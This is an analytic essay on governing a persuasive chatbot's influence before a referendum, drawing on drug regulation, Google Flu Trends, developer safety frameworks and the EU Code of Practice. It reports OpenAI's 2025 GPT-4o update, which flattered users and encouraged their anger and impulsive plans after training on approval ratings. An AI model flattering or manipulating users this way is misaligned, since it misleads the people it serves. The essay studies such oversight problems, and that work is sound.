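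The Environment Agency manages London's flood defences in a similar way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan calls for a decision by 2040 on how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, with the new defences in place by 2070. The agency monitors the sea level and can bring these dates forward if the sea rises faster than forecast. It can measure the sea directly with tide gauges, and the forecast gives it decades to act, whereas an AI developer with a referendum in eight weeks has no direct measure of its model's influence and much less time.

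For self-driving cars, the UL 4600 standard requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Philip Koopman, an engineer and the standard's main author, promotes their use. A suitable indicator would be how often a car illegally passes a stopped school bus. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 such violations by cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company. No one was hurt, but the violations showed that the cars did not reliably stop when children might be crossing. Violations continued after Waymo changed its software, and in December it issued a recall to update the software again.

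The school district's buses carry cameras, so it had its own evidence and could count violations without Waymo's help. The law defines the violation, and one recording is enough to prove it. But no recording of a conversation can prove that a chatbot has shifted public opinion, and an outsider who wants a holdout group needs the developer to create one.

Drug regulation is the closest parallel to the combined argument, because regulators have sometimes accepted weaker evidence before approval if the company agreed to collect stronger evidence afterwards. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued such a rule for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in heart attacks and similar events had to be below 80 per cent. If it was between 30 and 80 per cent, the company had to run another trial after approval to show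 that it was below 30 per cent.

Scirica and colleagues published the results of one such trial, of the drug saxagliptin, in 2013. Among 16,492 patients, the drug did not change the overall rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 12 per cent, so the drug passed easily. But 3.5 per cent of the patients who took it went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who took a placebo. In 2016, the FDA added a warning about heart failure to the label.

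A chatbot could similarly pass its registered test on average opinion and still do harm that the test doesn't measure, such as making both sides more hostile. The FDA could demand the trial because it decides which drugs companies may sell, whereas no agency approves chatbots before release. Doctors can also diagnose heart failure in a single patient, but nobody can detect a one-point shift in a single voter's opinion. Even with these advantages, the drug warning came more than two years after the trial was published.

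### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then reversed it after finding a problem with the model's behaviour. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

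Before release, most of the evidence looked good:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of knowledge, behaviour and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users, with no test for flattery among the checks before release |
| Random comparison with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Experts who chatted with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

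OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users had liked it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and it later called the decision to release "the wrong call".

The random comparison had much the same design as a holdout experiment, but OpenAI measured whether people liked the model. People often like flattery, so the harmful change looked like an improvement. A developer that tracked satisfaction during a referendum could make the same mistake, since voters may enjoy talking to a chatbot that is changing their minds.

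OpenAI had also not forecast how much the model would flatter people, so no model-error trigger could have fired. The experts' unease was the best warning, but it was not quantified and the company had no rule for acting on it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good. This usefully supplements numerical triggers, although it again relies on the company's judgement.

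OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) confirms that widespread user complaints came before the rollback.

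The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI used two of the four responses in the right order, first making a quick partial fix, then returning to the earlier model. The case shows that a large developer can reverse an update within days when it wants to. In the referendum example, however, the developer would act 51 days after release, even if it responded within two days of the alarm.

OpenAI's response to complaints about flattery is weaker evidence that a developer would respond the same way to a shift in opinion. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations and post examples, and the complaints were embarrassing enough to give OpenAI a commercial reason to act. A shift of 3.6 points would produce no such examples. The developer would have to act against a product that people liked on the basis of a survey, possibly while one side in the campaign was praising the chatbot for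 its honesty.

### What developers' frameworks promise

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It gives no number for "substantially".

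Once a model reaches the critical level, Google must supplement its risk assessment with a safety case, which must be reviewed before the model's general release. Below that level, Google treats the model's risk of severe manipulation as acceptable. The new version also introduces lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' aims), not for manipulation. A chatbot that slightly influences millions of people could therefore stay below the critical level, and this framework would not require a safety case for it.

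Google's safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring". An earlier version said they might be updated if monitoring made this necessary, and the December review asked what would count as necessary. The new wording drops that condition and still doesn't explain when monitoring would make an update necessary. Google sends important changes to a safety case to the "appropriate governance function" for review, but it doesn't say who that is, how soon they must decide or which measurement would require them to act.

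Vague wording also makes a framework hard to enforce. The review notes that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. For example, a company that has said only that it "may" update a safety case has hardly broken a commitment if it doesn't.

Google also argues against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation, on the grounds that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other risks and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This argument concerns protecting the model's weights from theft and unauthorized changes, not monitoring after release. Google still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for its weapons and hacking levels.

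Slow harm leaves more time to respond only if someone is measuring it. In the referendum example, the harm builds up over weeks, and the alarm still comes too late to prevent most of it. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without the monitoring, and Google could not take it back. The slower pace is therefore a reasonable argument for less expensive security only if defenders can detect the influence, and Google's framework doesn't show that they can.

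Another provision could weaken limits across the industry. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is weaker for influence than for a weapon recipe. A second copy of a recipe adds little, but influence accumulates, and a second persuasive chatbot can reach people who never used the first. The review warns that companies that measure their risks against each other's could all lower their standards over time.

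The other two large developers have promised less about persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so a shift in opinion would not trigger any of the severe-risk safeguards in that version. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode covers a model's personality and tendency to deceive, which overlap with influence, but does not include measuring what users come to believe.

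In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. The review found one rule in the policy that would suit the combined argument well. It required Anthropic, for models that needed stronger safeguards, to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show a system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to set up a process for regular reviews. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so neither passage is a guide to its current commitments.

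### What the EU requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not cover a chatbot that changes opinions with accurate arguments. The Act also classes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum as high-risk, but the duties for such systems do not apply yet, and a general assistant is not intended for that purpose.

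For the most capable general-purpose models, developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code of Practice describes how they can do this. It is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and companies may comply with the Act in other ways. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counts 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

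Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess. OpenAI therefore has to assess it in Europe even though its own framework dropped persuasion. The European Commission defines it as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages. This definition clearly covers a campaign that uses a chatbot to mislead voters, but it may not cover an ordinary assistant that shifts opinions without anyone intending it, because the shift would not be "strategic". However, signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes.

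The Code allows for both parts of the combined argument. It lists simulations among the ways to evaluate a model before release, and it requires signatories to monitor the model's effects afterwards. It also suggests staged access, in which the developer adds users gradually as monitoring results arrive. However, it lets the developer describe the risk in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, which no survey result could disprove. Its suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting and watching social media, but not opinion surveys with a comparison group.

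Signatories must also divide the risk of manipulation into measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached. They must define these levels by what the model can do, though they may add estimates of risk or other measures. A developer could therefore include a limit on how far opinions shift, but only alongside a limit on the model's capabilities. The developer must also leave a safety margin that reflects how accurate similar assessments have been. If its earlier forecasts had been wrong by a factor of three, a predicted shift of 1.2 points would be too close to a limit of 3.0, because the actual shift could be 3.6.

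The Code's nearest equivalent to a trigger is in the report that each developer that has signed it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". If one of these conditions occurs, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, the developer must assess the risks again and update the report. The second case is very close to a model-error trigger. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

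A developer could list its referendum triggers among these conditions, which would turn a private promise into a commitment to a regulator. It could also list a condition too vague for anyone to tell whether it had been met, because the Code calls for conditions that are "reasonably foreseeable" but doesn't require them to be numerical.

The Code does more than Google's framework to meet the four conditions for a credible commitment, but it leaves gaps:

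| Condition | Google's framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | An unnamed "governance function" | Executives responsible for the risk, overseen by a board committee or similar body and monitored by an executive who doesn't run research or products |
| Deadline | None for acting on monitoring results | A "reasonable" time to update the report |
| Outside sight of the data | Google aims to inform authorities if a model at the critical level poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety | The AI Office sees the full report, and outside evaluators can test the model, but they have no right to records of its use |
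| Fixed threshold | Google may raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it | The developer may change its framework but must record how and why |

(The arrangement of executives in the table is one that the Code accepts as sufficient, and companies may choose another.)

The Code sets no precise deadline for acting on monitoring results, but it does set deadlines for reporting. A developer must usually update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The incident report must give the start and end dates, the people affected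 and the chain of events. A gradual shift in opinion has no clear start and no identifiable victim, and the developer may not learn of it for weeks, so the incident deadlines would rarely apply.

The Code also requires a new assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change that materially alters a model's capabilities or tendencies. This rule could fail if a developer mistakes a material change for a minor one, because it would not think a new assessment was needed. OpenAI made this kind of mistake with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which came out before the Code. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

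Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shortly before enforcement began, the AI Office and the signatories were still working out how to monitor models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that they met on 17 July to discuss how information about real-world use could complement tests before release.

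These powers give the developer's promise some outside backing, because the Commission can demand data a company would rather withhold and can act if the company does not. But the Commission can only demand data that exist, so if the developer never created a holdout group or surveyed its users before release, no request for information will show what those users would have believed without the chatbot.

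## Does a passed check make weak simulation evidence strong?

A passed check strengthens the case for a chatbot only if a chatbot with too much influence would probably have failed it. In the referendum example, the survey of people who discussed the vote is a good check on the chatbot's direct effect. Spillover was the main reason for running a simulation, but the developer can't afford a comparable check on it, so the evidence on spillover stays about as weak as it was before release.

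### What silence is worth

Suppose a board believes before release that there is a 30 per cent chance that a chatbot's influence exceeds the limit. The monitoring has an 80 per cent chance of detecting excessive influence and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. In 1,000 such releases, influence would exceed the limit in 300, and the monitoring would miss 60 of them. It would also raise no alarm in 665 of the other 700. Influence would therefore exceed the limit in 60 of the 725 releases with no alarm, or about 8 per cent.

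With only 10 per cent power, the monitoring would miss 270 of the 300, and the chance of excessive influence after a silent result would be 270/935, or 29 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance before release, *w* the power and *a* the false-alarm rate, the chance after silence is

*p*(1 − *w*) / [*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

| Power | Chance of excessive influence after silence | After an alarm |
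|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 10% | 29% | 46% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |

The simulation affects this calculation only through the starting figure. If the board trusted the simulation enough to start from 10 per cent, silence would lower the chance to 2 per cent with strong monitoring, but weak monitoring would lower it only to 9.5 per cent.

A pair of ordinary national polls would be very weak monitoring. If spillover raised the shift among all adults to 0.36 points, ten times the direct effect, two polls of 1,000 people would trigger an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the chatbot had no effect.

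### Checks that can fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar point without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false. A test's "severity" is the probability that it would have done so.

Severity depends on the survey's result as well as its size. For the claim that the shift is below the harm limit of 3.0 points, severity is the probability that the survey would have given a higher estimate than it did if the real shift were exactly 3.0 points.

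| People per group | Estimated shift (points) | Severity for "below 3.0" |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.3 | 99.6% |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 68% |

With 3,000 people per group, the harm trigger was set to fire at 2.46 points, so it would not fire in either of the first two cases, although the evidence is much better in the first. The developer should therefore publish the estimate and the sample size, not just that no trigger fired.

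Researchers can choose data in a way that makes a check impossible to fail. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes a model that Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins developed at Duke University to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Researchers normally test such a model on data they did not use to build it, but a student reported that the team had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

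A developer would repeat this mistake if it left out the regions where its forecast did worst, perhaps arguing that the survey data there were poor. The data may be poor, but the developer has to judge that before it sees how well the forecast did.

### Does the simulation do any work?

Good monitoring can lower the chance of excessive influence from 30 to 8 per cent without the simulation, so a critic could conclude that the simulation is unnecessary. Its defenders can answer that it helps the developer decide what to measure and where, a use of simulations that Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate".

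Suppose that, if the chatbot is too influential, the excess is concentrated in one of 50 groups of voters, and the developer can survey only five groups. If it picks them at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of including the right one. With 80 per cent power to detect the excess within that group, the overall power is 8 per cent. If the simulation ranks the right group among its top five half the time, the overall power rises to 40 per cent. If the survey then raises no alarm, the board's probability that the chatbot is too influential falls from 30 per cent to 21 per cent, compared with 29 per cent when the groups are picked at random. The simulation can be wrong about the size of every effect and still be useful if it ranks the groups better than chance.

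But nobody has shown that simulations can rank real groups this way. Relying on the ranking also lets an error in the simulation weaken the monitoring too, because the developer won't survey a group that the simulation wrongly rates as safe. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing one or two of the five groups at random.

The simulation is less useful for justifying the first release. The developer could instead rely on the experimental upper bound on influence that claim 4 requires, and keep the release small enough for that much influence to be tolerable. That bound omits spillover, which only the simulation estimates, but the spillover estimate is the part of the simulation with the least evidence behind it. The critic is therefore right that the simulation does little to show that influence is small, but wrong to dismiss it as a way of planning the monitoring.

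### Different models, same reading

Even a correct prediction may come from a wrong model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total doesn't reveal how many of each the person bought. Spillover raises the same difficulty. Suppose an enormous survey found that the chatbot had shifted the average opinion of all adults by 0.144 points. At least three models would fit:

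| Spillover rate *r* | Direct effect, averaged over all adults (points) | Shift among users who discussed the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.036 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.144 | 4.8 |

The models imply different actions for the developer. If *r* is 0, the chatbot has exceeded the harm limit of 3.0 points among its users, but restricting it would stop all new influence. If *r* is 0.75, its effect on users is well below the limit, but they will keep persuading other people after the developer restricts the chatbot.

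Another kind of measurement can resolve the ambiguity. If we also know the shopper bought seven pieces of fruit, there must be four apples and three oranges. Similarly, a developer that measured the shift among all adults as well as among users could work out *r*. But the developer can afford to survey only the users, and nobody else will survey all adults before the vote. A shift of 1.2 points among users is compatible with any value of *r*.

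Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this. Ye and colleagues point out that simulated people may form similar political clusters in every run while individuals end up in different clusters each time. Repeated runs could therefore show a stable overall pattern even when the process behind it is unstable.

Beating a rival forecast is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the simulation predicts a shift of 1.2 points, a rival forecast predicts no lasting shift, and a survey of 3,000 people per group measures a shift of 1.9. That result is 42 times as probable if the real shift is 1.2 as it is if the real shift is zero, but only 2.4 times as probable as it is if the real shift is 3.0, the harm limit. Strong evidence against a zero shift hardly shows that the real shift is 1.2. Mayo calls this mistake "non-exhaustive contrastivism", meaning that a hypothesis looks well supported because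 it beat one poor alternative.

The survey measures direct influence, so the developer can show that this influence is below the limit even if its model is wrong. But any claim about spillover or about what a restriction would achieve depends on the model being right, and the monitoring cannot show that it is.

### A model that fitted the past

In November 2008, Google Flu Trends began using web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Google's engineers had built the system by comparing 50 million common searches with official figures for 2003 to 2007 and keeping the 45 that matched best. Google revised the system after it missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared both versions with the official figures using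 *R*², the share of the variation in those figures that the estimates account for.

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| National *R*² in the period used to build it | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| National *R*² afterwards | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Worst failure | Detected 3 per cent of the extra illness in the spring 2009 wave | Estimated 2.7 times the real amount of extra illness in winter 2012/13 |

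("Extra illness" means doctor's visits for flu-like symptoms above the level expected for the time of year.)

For the winter of 2012/13, the revised model's *R*² was 0.90. Its estimates rose and fell with the real figures but were far too high. A developer that checked only whether its predictions rose and fell with public opinion could miss an error of this size.

Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed and that the epidemics differed in season, region and the ages of those affected. A chatbot's influence could change for similar reasons. In a crisis, people ask different questions and may trust the answers more. A new model may be more persuasive, as the later version of GPT-4o was. Someone who wants to misuse the chatbot will look for conditions that the developer has not tested. The failure of Google Flu Trends shows that a close fit to four years of data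 can be a poor guide to the next event. It doesn't show how often social simulations will fail, because Google Flu Trends estimated current illness and did not simulate a society.

Monitoring may go a year without an alarm and still not have tested a crisis, because none occurred. If each week has a 2 per cent chance of a crisis, the chance of 50 weeks without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

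Regular correction can make forecasts more accurate. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, adjusted Google's flu estimates with data from the previous three weeks, which reduced the error by 44 per cent over five seasons and by 80 per cent in 2012/13. But official flu figures arrive within a week or two, whereas the developer waits five weeks for its first survey of lasting effects and never gets a usable figure for the whole population. It could correct its forecast of the direct effect this way, but not its forecast of spillover.

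The developer can also limit its claim to the model, period and conditions that it has tested. The argument then no longer applies when a crisis begins, which may be when the chatbot has the most influence. Because past success alone doesn't justify continuing outside the tested conditions, the developer needs a restriction that takes effect automatically when conditions leave that range.

### Blaming something else

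Suppose the survey finds a shift of 2.6 points among users who discussed the referendum. This is below the harm limit but above the predicted range of 0.6 to 2.0. The developer could decide that the simulation is wrong. It could also blame the survey, the usage forecast or the assumed network of friends, and keep its conclusion that the chatbot is safe.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed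 to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

Blaming another assumption can therefore be right or wrong, and logic alone doesn't tell the developer which. But some explanations are still better than others. An introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarizes the reply of the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that the problem is harmless in its true form and false in its dramatic form. Astronomers could test for Neptune by pointing a telescope at the predicted place. Each of the developer's excuses also has consequences that it can check:

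| What the developer blames | What should then also be true |
|---|---|
| The survey compared groups that were too different | The groups also diverge on a subject that users never discuss with the chatbot |
| People had more conversations than forecast | The records show the extra conversations, and people who had only one shifted by about 1.2 points |
| Friends who also used the chatbot reinforced its arguments | Users with few such friends shifted less |

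If the developer doesn't make these checks, explaining away alarms also makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that influence is not excessive. Suppose analysts explain away half of all alarms, whether true or false. Monitoring with 80 per cent power then has an effective power of only 40 per cent. The chance of excessive influence when no alarm remains rises from 8 to 21 per cent, even though the survey is as good as before.

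### Revision and rescue

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a reasonable change to a theory from an evasive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he judged a series of theories instead of a single one. He called a series "progressive" if each new version predicts something the previous one did not and some of those predictions come true. He called it "degenerating" if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. By this standard, a change to a safety case is a revision if it gives the argument a new way to be wrong, and a rescue if it only protects the conclusion.

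Google's first change to its flu model was a revision by this standard. The new version matched the spring wave of 2009 well, but this was weak evidence because Google had built it using data from that wave. The autumn wave was a better test. The model put the national peak in the right week and estimated about 74 per cent of the extra illness. Three years later it was badly wrong, so a successful revision doesn't guarantee later accuracy. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

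When other researchers failed to replicate Potti's cancer model, he tried to save it by dismissing their result because they had not used his method. But his method had hidden the model's unreliability.

Five rules would help a developer and its reviewers to tell the two apart:

1. Examine welcome and unwelcome results equally closely. A developer that checks its comparison group only after a high reading will find reasons to reject only high readings.
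2. State which assumption was wrong and use the correction to predict the result of a measurement that nobody has made yet.
3. Carry the correction through the whole argument. If people had twice as many conversations as forecast and each one added the same amount, the direct effect on the country also doubles, from 0.036 to 0.072 points.
4. Keep any restriction on the chatbot in place until the new result arrives.
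5. Count the attempts. If a worthless simulation has a 20 per cent chance of passing each new check by luck, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. After two failures, the developer should stop using the simulation as evidence.

The fourth rule is stricter than scientific practice. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun, but nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory. Astronomers were right to keep the theory in the meantime, and doing so harmed nobody. But a developer that keeps its chatbot on the market while waiting for better evidence puts other people's opinions at risk.

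### People who never agreed

Participants in the persuasion experiments agreed to take part in a study, and the patients at Duke signed up for a trial, although the model behind it did not work. A voter who hears a chatbot's arguments from a neighbour has not agreed to take part in any study. If the simulation is weak, the developer learns from the release whether the chatbot has too much influence, so the release is an experiment on that voter.

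Newspapers, search engines and rival chatbots also change people's opinions without the consent of everyone affected, withholding a useful chatbot has downsides, and no developer could get consent from everyone its users might talk to. These are good reasons not to demand individual consent, but they don't entitle a developer to proceed on its own authority when its board sees a 30 per cent chance of intolerable influence. An independent public body could decide on the public's behalf, as with the harm limit, although this is weaker than personal consent.

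Some effects also can't be undone. Most of the opinion shift after a conversation fades within months, but a referendum result stands even if every voter later returns to their original opinion. The alarm comes too late for this vote, so the monitoring mainly helps with later releases. The voters in this referendum would bear the risk, and others would benefit from what the developer learned.

If the developer released the chatbot to only a tenth of users, it would change about 2,000 votes instead of the 20,000 guessed earlier, which would matter only in a very close referendum. Waiting until after the vote would avoid even that, but it would leave the chatbot's influence on a referendum largely untested. The developer can't measure an untested influence on voters without exposing them to it. When the result is hard to reverse, protecting voters should come first, even though the developer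 learns less and the chatbot corrects fewer of the voters' mistakes.
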